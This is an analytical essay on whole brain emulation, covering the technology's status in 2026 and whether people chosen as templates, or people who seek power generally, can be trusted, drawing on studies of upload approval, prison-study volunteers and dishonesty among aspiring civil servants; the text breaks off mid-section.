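# Choosing whose minds to emulate, and whether people given great power can be trusted

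## What brain emulation is and why the choice of person matters

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of that person's mind as software. The copy is called an emulation, or an upload in older writing. The person scanned is its template, and every later copy descends from that one scan. Nobody has emulated a human being. The idea interests people who study long-term risks because a few early emulations might gather a great deal of power. The owner of a large enough computer could duplicate an emulation, pause it and perhaps run it faster than a living person thinks. Some also favour an emulation-first path, a strategy in which emulated humans arrive before, or instead of, powerful AI built from scratch. Its appeal is that software copied from a person should start out with a person's values, though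 which values depends on who is scanned.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording what a brain does, mapping how its cells connect, and building a computer model from both. Recording needs a living brain. Electrodes inserted into the tissue pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, from hundreds to a few thousand cells. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse whose cells carry a fluorescent marker of their activity, but too slowly to catch every spike.

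A brain can be mapped only after death. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, take it out of the skull, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

The brain does not survive scanning because the map has to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, which takes image elements about 10 nanometres across. Functional MRI works through an intact skull but cannot resolve single neurons, and light microscopes cannot see far into living tissue. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses, but it also requires a preserved brain cut into pieces. With any method now available, a human template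 would have to die before the scan.

The modelling happens in software. A simple digital neuron adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A more detailed one tracks individual ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modellers adjust the numbers in these equations until the output matches recordings from real cells. They then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs move the body and the movement changes what it senses next.

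Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes produce its behavior. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory itself or report that there was none. The distinction matters for trust because a simulation can copy how a person behaved in situations on record, and few people have a record of behaving well with enormous power.

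### What sets an emulated person apart

A president or dictator has one body and limited working hours, and has to delegate to people with aims of their own, but an emulation could delegate to copies of itself. Copying an emulation requires only the hardware to run the copy, so a government or company that trusted one emulated administrator could have a thousand by the next morning, all with the same memories and flaws. Carl Shulman, who wrote about this prospect in 2010, called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims.

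Operators could also keep a saved state of an emulation, a snapshot from which they can start identical copies at any time. They could put the same snapshot through many trials before giving any copy real responsibility. But they could also abuse it by restarting a reluctant emulation, with no memory of the last attempt, until some argument or threat worked.

Speed-up, the number of hours an emulation experiences for each hour of ordinary time, is less certain, because it depends on computers that nobody has built. At a speed-up of ten, an emulation would experience the four years of a term of office in under five months of ordinary time. It also would not die of old age. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, imagine a Hitler or Stalin who controls advanced AI and has uploaded his mind, and conclude that such a ruler's hold on power could become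 permanent.

However much power emulations have, they run on machines that somebody owns. The owner can switch an emulation off, copy it without its consent or sell it computing time, so who rules depends only partly on whose mind is emulated.

### The state of the technology in late 2026

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and a few for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

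Recording neural activity is further behind. No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. Modellers of a human brain would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

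The closest thing to a model of a whole human brain dates from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. The researchers had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of the study author's own brain. The result was nothing like an emulation of that person, but the choice of brain may hint at how people pick templates when nobody has set a rule.

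The demonstration that drew most attention in 2026 was a video from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result.

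The virtual brain is a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, built earlier with colleagues. Every neuron has the same settings, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is w × A_ij, where A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, negative if j inhibits its targets, and w is a single constant for the whole brain that the modellers found by trial and error. Every 15 milliseconds the program exchanges data between brain and body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain then make the body turn, advance, groom or eat. Eon's engineers set the strength of the links between these neurons and the body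 by hand. Separate controllers that had already learned to imitate walking flies move the legs. The simulated eyes have little effect on what the fly does.

Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus objected to this design in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, suggesting that any random network connected to that body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had illustrated the problem by joining a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A peer reviewer of their paper, *The digital sphinx*, called Eon's talk of brain uploading deceptive. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, judged that Eon's fly fell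 short of a functional upload, because a test of emulation has to look at activity inside the brain as well as at behaviour. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

The criticism applies more to the video than to the underlying brain model. Shiu's earlier work, which simulated the brain without a body, predicted some of the circuits behind feeding and grooming from wiring alone, so a connectome clearly carries part of the information an emulation needs.

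*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* had asked how the model could control a body when it seemed to have no counterpart to a spinal cord. Later in the year Janelia, with help from Google, narrowed this gap by releasing a connectome of a male fly that includes this part of the nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had it "playing" video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement; the maker of one had overtrained it on a single piece of music. In September he judged that nobody had uploaded a fly.

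Eon Systems lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger among the features largely missing from its emulated fly. Those omissions would be serious for anyone choosing a person to emulate, because drugs, hormones and lack of sleep alter people's mood and judgement without rewiring their brains. A copy with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry might reason fluently and still have a different temperament from the person the selectors approved.

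### When the choice would matter

Most people who have studied the timing expect AI to match human abilities before human emulation arrives. Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, thinks a well-tested emulation of a fly or larval fish could be three to eight years away, with a mouse possible in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. These dates are optimistic, and Schons says the human one could be off by 20 to 50 years. Researchers cited by MIT's McGovern Institute expect a mouse connectome alone to take another 10 to 15 years. AI will speed up some of the work, especially tracing neurons, but Schons doubts it will speed up the whole process as much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged.

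Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, not modelled on any one person, because modellers will pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. Choosing whom to emulate becomes possible only when a scan can preserve one person's memories and character, which is harder and will come later.

The emulation-first path therefore looks unlikely unless something holds AI back, most clearly a long halt to its development. If governments stopped the building of more capable systems for decades but kept funding neuroscience, emulations might be the next powerful minds to appear. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* emphasizes a further problem with this path. Researchers cannot reach whole emulations without making partial ones, and AI developers could use what those reveal about the brain to build more capable AI first.

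The choice of whom to emulate could still matter if advanced AI arrives before brain emulation. The AI might do much of the remaining neuroscience, and people who distrusted the AI might then want emulated humans to supervise it. Or a ruler who already controlled powerful AI might order a scan of his own brain, as in the scenario Althaus and Baumann describe, and then there would be no selection process.

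### From Bostrom's warning to a four-step argument

The worry about a single emulated person goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which supposes that uploads come before human-level AI. An upload is easier to improve than a brain, because engineers can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its design. Past a certain point, the improved mind might work out how to improve itself further, with each version better than the last at designing its successor. If this happened suddenly, one upload would become superhuman while everyone else stayed at roughly the same level, and it could use its lead to stop anyone else from uploading. The future would then reflect the preferences of "one particular egoistical upload".

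Bostrom's scenario depends on the improvement happening "suddenly". If it took years, or if emulations of several people started at the same level, rivals would have time to respond. Bostrom also gives no advice in the passage on whose brain to scan. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann recommended screening candidates for malevolence, especially the first people to be emulated. By malevolence they mean markedly high levels of the dark traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate and deceive for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and Althaus and Baumann worry about the extreme end.

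Their case relies on the personalities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They acknowledge that historians may be quicker to see malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or ideology may explain more of the harm than character does. They also concede that competition among emulations could bring malevolence back even if none of the first ones were malevolent.

The warning and the proposed remedy together depend on four things: who comes forward, who passes screening, how power changes them, and what restrains them. Suppose p is the chance that a dangerous person gets through recruitment and screening, c the chance that power makes a sound person dangerous, and r the chance that outside restraints hold, whoever the person is. The chance of ending up with someone both dangerous and unrestrained is then (p + (1 − p)c)(1 − r). Even perfect selection, which reduces p to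 zero, leaves a chance of c(1 − r). Making more copies does not spread the risk in p, because all the copies come from the same person. Nobody can measure these quantities in emulations, so the evidence has to come from living people who sought power, held it or accepted limits on it.

Recruitment comes first because of adverse selection, the tendency of an opportunity to attract the people least suited to be given it. Althaus and Baumann think that people with dark traits may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders, partly because Machiavellian and narcissistic people crave power and fame. If so, the base rate of these traits (how common they are in a group before anyone is tested) would be higher among volunteers than in the public. A lottery would avoid that, since people drawn at random are as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. It is less clear whom a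 procedure that kills the volunteer would attract, since it might appeal both to people who want power and to people who are terminally ill.

How well screening works depends on the test's validity, which is the correlation between its scores and the later behaviour it is meant to predict. Most current measures of dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can game. Selectors would also be testing the living candidate, so if the scan altered the candidate's temperament, even an accurate result might not apply to the emulation.

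Althaus and Baumann describe malevolent traits as fairly stable over a lifetime. If character stays that steady under power too, choosing the right person could be most of what it takes to make an emulation trustworthy. But the findings on stability come from people living ordinary lives, and no one has yet had a thousand working copies of himself or the option of redesigning his own mind. If such a life would change almost anyone, choosing a trustworthy person to emulate matters less than the conditions under which the emulation runs.

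Restraining people in power is the one step that does not require anyone to judge their character correctly. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit good and bad rulers alike. They work partly because a ruler needs other people, who can refuse orders, and because every ruler eventually dies. Emulation would weaken both limits. It would also add a new one, since whoever owns the computers could stop the program, but this check works only while the owner and the emulation are not on the same side.

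## Who approves of mind uploading: a survey of 1,007 people

If emulation attracts the wrong people, opinions about it might already show this. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people with dark traits approve of mind uploading more than others do.

The researchers, most of them at the University of Helsinki, recruited 1,043 people through Prolific, a website that pays members to take part in studies. They dropped anyone who failed attention checks, was not a native English speaker, or finished the 40-minute survey in under 15 minutes. That left 1,007 people with an average age of 37.6, of whom 46% were men and about 60% had a degree.

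### Henry Willington's upload

Respondents first filled in the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but none for sadism. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" (Machiavellianism) and "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" (psychopathy). They also rated how disgusting they would find various experiences, some of them sexual, and judged twelve dilemmas in which harming one person would usually save others. The researchers call willingness to accept the harm "utilitarian".

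Respondents then read a story set in 2050. Henry Willington, a 42-year-old neuroscientist who has left his university to work alone, wants to be the first to move a human mind onto a computer. Permits for human experiments would take a long time, and he trusts his method, so he tries it on himself. He injects a swarm of cell-sized machines that copy his neurons into the computer one by one. A machine takes the place of each copied neuron and acts on the computer's instructions. When the computer holds the whole brain, it disconnects the machines. Henry's body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. The researchers chose this gradual procedure, which the roboticist Hans Moravec first described, so that respondents would not have to think about two Henrys at once.

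Nine questions measured approval. They included how moral, acceptable and appealing respondents found Henry's decision, whether it made them angry, whether he deserved punishment, and whether the law should forbid what he did.

Approval correlated 0.18 with Machiavellianism, 0.15 with psychopathy and −0.01 with narcissism. It correlated more strongly with utilitarian judgments (0.26) and most strongly with sexual disgust (−0.32), so people more prone to sexual disgust tended to approve less. Machiavellianism and approval share about 3% of their variation, which is the square of their correlation.

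### The prediction that failed

Laakasuo and colleagues posted their predictions online before collecting any data. They expected psychopathy to predict approval because writers on AI risk had stressed that trait. One of those writers, Kaj Sotala, supplied the first version of the Henry story. The researchers mainly used a structural equation model, which estimates several links between traits at once and allows for error in the questionnaires. In the model as first planned, psychopathy had a weak link with approval. That link stopped being significant when the researchers removed another link that was not significant.

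The researchers then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism. This model fitted the data better, and Machiavellianism predicted approval even after they controlled for utilitarian judgments and sexual disgust. When they included all three dark traits, only Machiavellianism predicted approval, though these larger models fitted less well. They describe this work as exploratory in the body of the paper but attribute the result to a preregistered model in the abstract, which is misleading. Trying a second trait after the first gives a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely.

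Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the basic correlation. In a sample this large, 0.18 is nearly six standard errors from zero, far more than needed to allow for testing three traits. It is less clear that Machiavellianism is the trait responsible. The researchers suggest that psychopathy goes with impulsiveness, whereas uploading would appeal to someone who plans for power over the long term. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also correlated 0.53 with each other and almost equally with approval, so it is hard to separate their effects in this survey.

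Henry also doesn't wait for his permits, so a person who thinks rules are for other people might approve of him because he ignored the rules, whatever they thought of uploading. All nine questions are about Henry or what he did, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people approved of uploading or of ignoring the rules. A second version of the story in which Henry waits for his permits would have helped.

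### From approving to volunteering

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people with antisocial personalities might be disproportionately likely to upload their minds, but their questions are too limited to show this. They did not ask respondents whether they would upload their own minds. The closest they came to asking what respondents wanted for themselves was a question about how appealing Henry's decision was.

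The group makes a similar distinction in a later paper, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), where they point out that most people do not need glasses, yet hardly anyone condemns those who wear them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), some readers were told that the scientist's heart stopped during the upload and others that it kept beating. This made no difference to their approval, which suggests that approval does not always reflect considerations that would presumably matter to someone deciding whether to be uploaded.

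The sample is another weak point. About 65% of respondents were atheists or agnostics, and the researchers warn that Prolific users are probably more curious and open-minded than the public. Laakasuo was less careful in an interview for Dolan's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), where he called it "more or less" a random sample of native English speakers. He added that the study was not about people who call themselves transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present limits. Transhumanists seem much more likely to volunteer for uploading than the average Prolific user, and the paper recommends repeating the survey with them.

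The group's other studies point to more ordinary reasons for approval. The 2018 paper reports on 952 people in four samples: American online workers, two groups of visitors to a Finnish public library, and Finnish students. In all four, science fiction fans approved more and people who valued moral purity approved less. Religious people approved less in the American sample, but in Finland religion had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for moral values. The researchers measured fear of death in only one sample. People who feared death more approved more, although the link faded when the analysis included sexual disgust. The researchers also report that people who condemn suicide were more favourable to uploading, but describe the suicide questionnaire as scored in the opposite direction, so that result is hard to interpret.

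One of the library samples, with 160 people, is directly relevant to dark traits because it included a measure of Honesty-Humility, a personality dimension on which manipulative people score low. Laakasuo and colleagues found no link between this measure and approval of mind uploading. This counts against the 2021 result, but not heavily, because a sample of 160 would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time.

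The 2023 paper uses the same 1,007 respondents, so it cannot confirm the 2021 findings. It reports that approval averaged 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed that nothing follows death, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their existence mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved less, with a correlation of −0.19, about as strong as the link with Machiavellianism. These results suggest a different sort of enthusiast, one who expects nothing after death and doubts that their life has mattered much. These analyses were also exploratory.

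Sexual disgust has repeatedly predicted disapproval of mind uploading, and Laakasuo told Dolan that the group "cannot make heads or tails" of why. The link with Machiavellianism comes from a single sample, and nobody outside the group appears to have replicated it.

### What a correlation of 0.18 would do to a pool of volunteers

Suppose, despite all this, that approval were a perfect guide to volunteering and that only the most approving 1% of people came forward. If approval follows a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the correlation gives their average Machiavellianism:

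0.18 × 2.67 ≈ 0.48 standard deviations above the public's mean.

The volunteers would vary almost as much as the public does, so about 6% of them would be more than two standard deviations above the public's mean, compared with 2.3% of the public.

A template drawn at random from the volunteers would be about two and a half times as likely to be highly Machiavellian as one drawn from the public, though the chance would still be only 6%. The risk rises with more templates. If a programme drew ten people at random, the chance of including at least one highly Machiavellian person would be about 46% with volunteers and 21% with the public.

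These figures depend heavily on the correlation, and nobody knows what it would be for actual volunteering. If it were 0.5, volunteers would average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and about 22% of them would be in the extreme group. If it were zero, volunteers would have the same average as everyone else. The same method puts volunteers 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for sexual disgust, so by these figures they would stand out more for low sexual disgust than for being manipulative.

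A high score is also weak evidence of the malevolence that worries Althaus and Baumann. The Machiavellianism scale includes "It's not wise to tell your secrets" and a statement about hiding things to protect one's reputation. Many guarded but harmless people would agree with both.

### People who have paid for brain preservation

People who arrange to have their brains preserved after death are the closest thing to real volunteers. They hope to be revived later, perhaps as software. Cryonics, the older method, stores a body or head at very low temperature. Some newer providers first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals.

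*Nectome All That I Know* (2026), by a customer who flew to Oregon to inspect the preservation company Nectome, gives an idea of how few such people there are. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest American providers, have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years. Almost certainly fewer than 50 people are preserved worldwide each year. The table combines the customer's figures with prices from Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page.

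| Provider | Price | People preserved by spring 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | $80,000 (head) to $200,000 (body), plus membership fees | About 250 | Sends an emergency team |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 | About 250 | No emergency team |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $45,000 (brain) or $100,000 (body) | 21 | Free to sign up; technicians travel within the continental US |
| Nectome | $250,000, with early discounts | None | Terminally ill clients only, who must die at a planned time in Oregon |

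Nectome's terms are the closest to what a destructive scan would require. Its founder, Aurelia Song, explains in *Less Dead* (2026) that the procedure has to start within twelve minutes of death, while the brain's blood vessels can still be flushed. Clients therefore have to use medical aid in dying, drinking lethal drugs that a doctor has prescribed. In Oregon, two doctors must first agree that the patient has less than six months to live. The company's first commercial sale was for a dog. Until the end of April 2026, it sold preservations in advance for $100,000 and discount cards for $20,000, which lower the price of preservation to zero after ten years. Buyers can transfer either to someone else.

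In 2018, Nectome had a waiting list of 25 people, including Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. Each person paid a refundable deposit, about £7,500 in Altman's case. Altman's place on the list shows that the idea can interest people who go on to hold a lot of power, but it is weak evidence about motive, because he could get his money back and at the time he ran Y Combinator, the investment firm that was backing Nectome.

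Customers' stated reasons are mostly undramatic. In the comments on *Less Dead*, one person had signed up after questioning the team about its science and finances. Another, who had grown richer from AI investments, was leaning towards paying $100,000 so that the company would still exist if he needed it. A third had been waiting for such a service since 1980 but wanted a few other people to go first. The customer who visited Oregon, already a member of Alcor, bought two discount cards and recommended the service to technology workers who might want to save a dying relative.

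None of them mentions power over other people. That is mildly reassuring, though a person who wanted such power would be unlikely to say so in a comment thread. The companies' advertising is no better evidence, since it shows only what they think will sell. Sparks Brain Preservation calls signing up "a courageous and altruistic decision", while the European provider Tomorrow Bio addresses "those who defy the end". Nobody appears to have tested these customers for dark traits, which would be cheap and more informative than another online panel.

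Even a test like that would cover only people who were buying uploading in order to survive. If early emulations came with authority over others, ambition might matter as much as it does in competition for public office.

The customers are also a much smaller fraction of people than the 1% in the worked example. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and fewer than one in a million of them choose preservation. With a correlation of 0.18, selecting this strongly for approval would put average Machiavellianism about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, with about 13% in the extreme group. But a survey of 1,007 people cannot show that the correlation holds among people this rare, and whether someone becomes a customer probably depends more on money, nationality and having heard of the service than on approval.

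### Who would agree to a fatal scan

Henry wakes up in the story, so readers don't have to decide whether to take the risk a real volunteer would face. With present methods, the person used as the template dies, and nobody can promise that an emulation will follow.

This would deter healthy people more than dying ones, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a person has L years left to live, the scan has a chance s of producing an emulation that they would regard as themselves, and the emulation would live for V years. Someone who cared only about living longer would accept if s × V were greater than L. One commenter on *Less Dead* puts the chance that ordinary cryonics works at 5%. If the scan had the same chance, a patient with six months left would accept for anything over ten years as an emulation, but a healthy person with 40 years left would need more than 800.

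The dying are therefore the natural volunteers, and in Oregon they are the only people who can lawfully arrange a death of this kind. They may volunteer for reasons unrelated to power. But they would tend to be old or very ill, and a scan would copy any damage the illness had done to the brain.

A healthy person would need an unusual reason to agree to be uploaded. Devoted people might have complete faith in the technology, or might be willing to die for what an emulation could do for others. They could be admirable or fanatical. Reckless people would agree because they gave little thought to the years they could lose. Others might accept poor odds because they place enormous value on what they would gain, such as immortality or power.

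A fatal scan might deter even people with the traits that predicted approval in the survey. A patient schemer has good reason to let others go first, but would have less reason to wait once the procedure was safe. Impulsive people are less willing to wait, so if Laakasuo and colleagues are right about why psychopathy predicted approval less well, psychopathy could be the more worrying trait among the first healthy volunteers.

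Nectome already lets its clients refuse destructive uploading altogether, or permit it only after 1,000 other people have gone through it and liked the result. They can also ask for cremation if the company is about to lose custody of their bodies, for instance after a major change of government. Each of these choices removes a cautious person from the pool of early templates. That would leave people who set no conditions, and any who had donated their bodies for experiments, which *Nectome All That I Know* suggests as an option for people who cannot afford the price.

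Some of the people in storage may not have volunteered, since Sparks Brain Preservation has a separate form for next of kin who want to preserve a relative. Nectome plans to interview its clients before they die, but about their wishes and capacity to consent, not their character. Nobody can interview a preserved brain, so anyone who later chose one to emulate would have to judge the person's character from whatever records they had left behind.

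## Who applies for power: prison guards, civil servants and politicians

Applying for a position takes effort, unlike approving of somebody else's upload, and researchers have tested many people who wanted positions with power over others. Some of these positions attract worse people than average and others attract better ones, and comparing the positions gives some idea of how to recruit a template.

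### An advertisement for prison life

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues at Stanford University advertised in a newspaper for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. They picked the 24 of 75 applicants who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They had planned to run it for one to two weeks but stopped after six days. By then guards were humiliating prisoners, and five prisoners had gone home in extreme distress. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful enough situation can make good people cruel.

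Because the roles were assigned at random, the guards were probably no crueller by nature than the prisoners. But all 24 had answered an advertisement about prison, and they may not have resembled other students. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, Carnahan and McFarland tested whether such an advertisement attracts unusual people. In 2004 they ran almost the same advertisement, offering $70 a day, in newspapers at three universities in Kentucky and Tennessee. At three others they left out the words "of prison life". Applicants filled in personality questionnaires by email. After excluding anyone who reported mental illness, a criminal record, repeated fights or thefts, or a family history of mental disorder or crime, they had 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the plain one. They then told the applicants that there would be no experiment.

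The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the approximate gap in standard deviations, worked out from the researchers' significance tests.

| Trait | Prison study | Plain study | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.20 | 2.52 | +0.9 |
| Social dominance (wanting some groups to rank above others) | 2.57 | 2.04 | +0.7 |
| Narcissism | 3.67 | 3.29 | +0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.99 | 2.71 | +0.6 |
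| Authoritarianism | 2.67 | 2.41 | +0.4 |
| Empathy | 3.39 | 3.63 | −0.4 |
| Altruism | 2.45 | 2.57 | −0.4 |

The gap in Machiavellianism is slightly larger than the one the upload survey would imply for the most approving 1% of people. But the prison volunteers scored near the midpoint on most scales, so they were not extreme. The researchers used one-sided tests, and the last three differences in the table would not be significant on the usual two-sided test. A statistical model using all seven traits correctly classified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers, so many volunteers seem to have been ordinary students who wanted the $70 a day.

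Volunteers might have given the answers they thought a prison researcher wanted. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying for one study or the other. Those two groups did not differ on any trait.

The plain advertisement brought in 61 usable applications within two weeks. The prison version brought in only 18, even with more time, from three universities with a similar total number of students. The researchers had to place it at two more universities to reach 30. Mentioning prison seems to have put most people off. If gentler students were more likely to be put off, that could explain the differences in the table even if the prison version attracted no additional aggressive students.

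Carnahan and McFarland published the study as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). Haney and Zimbardo, two of the original experimenters, objected that they blamed individual traits for behaviour that the situation had caused. McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that using the Stanford experiment as a model of how powerful situations are pays too little attention to who enters them. Neither side could settle the matter, because nobody had tested how the 2004 volunteers would behave in a prison.

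The original experiment has since become weaker evidence for either view. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* reports that tapes in Stanford's archive show the experimenters putting pressure on the guards. Haslam and Reicher's *Beyond the banality of evil* argues that perpetrators of atrocities act with care and conviction, and disputes the idea that ordinary people commit them without thinking. If that is right, screening templates for dark traits could miss a sincere believer in a terrible cause.

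Real jobs with coercive power do not always attract aggressive people. In *Trust the Police?*, Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) compared applicants to the German police with non-applicants in a trust game, where one player hands over money and another decides how much to give back. The police applicants gave back more and, when they were bystanders, spent more of their own money rewarding and punishing other players to enforce cooperation. This willingness to punish may be useful in police officers who are overseen by courts, but it is less reassuring in an emulation without oversight.

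### How dice reveal dishonest applicants

A government that trusted emulations would probably use them as administrators, so future civil servants are a closer comparison than prison guards. Their honesty is hard to measure because few people admit to being corrupt, so Hanna and Wang (2017) used a die-rolling task in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*.

They asked 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down each result, and paid them half a rupee for each point they reported. Honest totals would average 42 × 3.5 = 147 points, with a standard deviation of about 11. Only one honest person in a hundred would reach 173, so luck would account for about seven such students, but more than 220 (about 34%) reported at least that many points. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but the group had clearly cheated,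 and a higher total made it more likely that a given student had.

Of the students sampled, 43% wanted a government job. Those who reported more points were more likely to want one, by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation. Students who kept more of a sum they could have shared with charity also tended to prefer government jobs. Cheating was unrelated to ability, so an entrance exam that picked the most able applicants would not have made the intake any more or less honest.

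Hanna and Wang tested whether cheating at dice is related to cheating at work by giving the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the reward. Inspectors had already made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over two years. Nurses with dice totals above the median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been working. This is better validation than most honesty tests get, though skipping work is a minor offence compared with what an emulated administrator might do.

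Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Their sample was 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, the subjects from which the Danish state draws most of its administrators. In each of 40 rounds, a student silently guessed a number, saw a die roll on the screen and then reported the guess, earning about 33 US cents if it matched. A student who cheats in a share θ of the rounds should win a share 1/6 + (5/6)θ of them. Turning this around gives an estimate of θ from the number of wins, Y:

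θ = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6)

Someone who reported 20 correct guesses, for example, would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. By this measure, 14–17% of the students hardly ever cheated and 17–23% cheated nearly every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the rest.

Indian students who wanted government jobs were about 0.2 standard deviations more dishonest than those who did not, while Danish students who wanted them were about 0.25 standard deviations more honest. Neither gap is large. Both studies also rely on students' stated job preferences, though Barfort and colleagues followed 155 of the Danish students into work and found that these preferences predicted their actual jobs well.

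### Pay and the chance to steal

Pay could explain part of the contrast. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about $830 a month less in public jobs than in private ones, while many countries with serious corruption pay their officials more than private employers do. In the Danish sample, students who cared most about salary cheated more and were less interested in public service. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested in public service. Together, these two measures accounted for 30% of the difference in cheating between the groups.

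Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at nine pay gaps. When the private job paid about $3,300 a month more, those who chose the public one had a cheat rate of 31%, against 43% for the others. The difference in cheat rates shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid about $1,700 more. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that low pay keeps some dishonest people out of public jobs.

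The other explanation is that officials in India may have more chances to take bribes, which would attract people who want bribes. A comparison of two countries cannot separate this effect from the effect of pay, but a laboratory experiment in Colombia came closer. In *Self-Selection into Corruption* (2020), Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues gave 398 students in Bogotá a choice of two tasks. One was adding up numbers for a fee plus a bonus for each correct answer. The other, meant to resemble a public job, was dividing a fund worth about $4.50 among five charities, in private and using sealed envelopes, for a fixed fee. The fund was toy banknotes in some sessions and real money that students could pocket in others.

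About 31% of participants chose the charity task when the money was fake and about 21% when it was real. With real money, the worst cheats in an earlier dice game were somewhat more likely to choose the task, while everyone else was 17 percentage points less likely. Around seven in ten of those who chose it with real money kept some of the money.

In a third set of sessions, students chose the charity task expecting toy notes but received real ones. Fewer than 10% of them stole anything. Brassiolo and colleagues conclude that the stealing came mainly from who chose the task and hardly at all from temptation during it. Their figures also imply that the loss of honest students mattered more than the arrival of thieves. Out of every 100 students offered the task with toy notes, about 28 would have taken it and left real money alone, compared with only about six when real notes were on offer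 from the start.

I would not read too much into the near absence of temptation.

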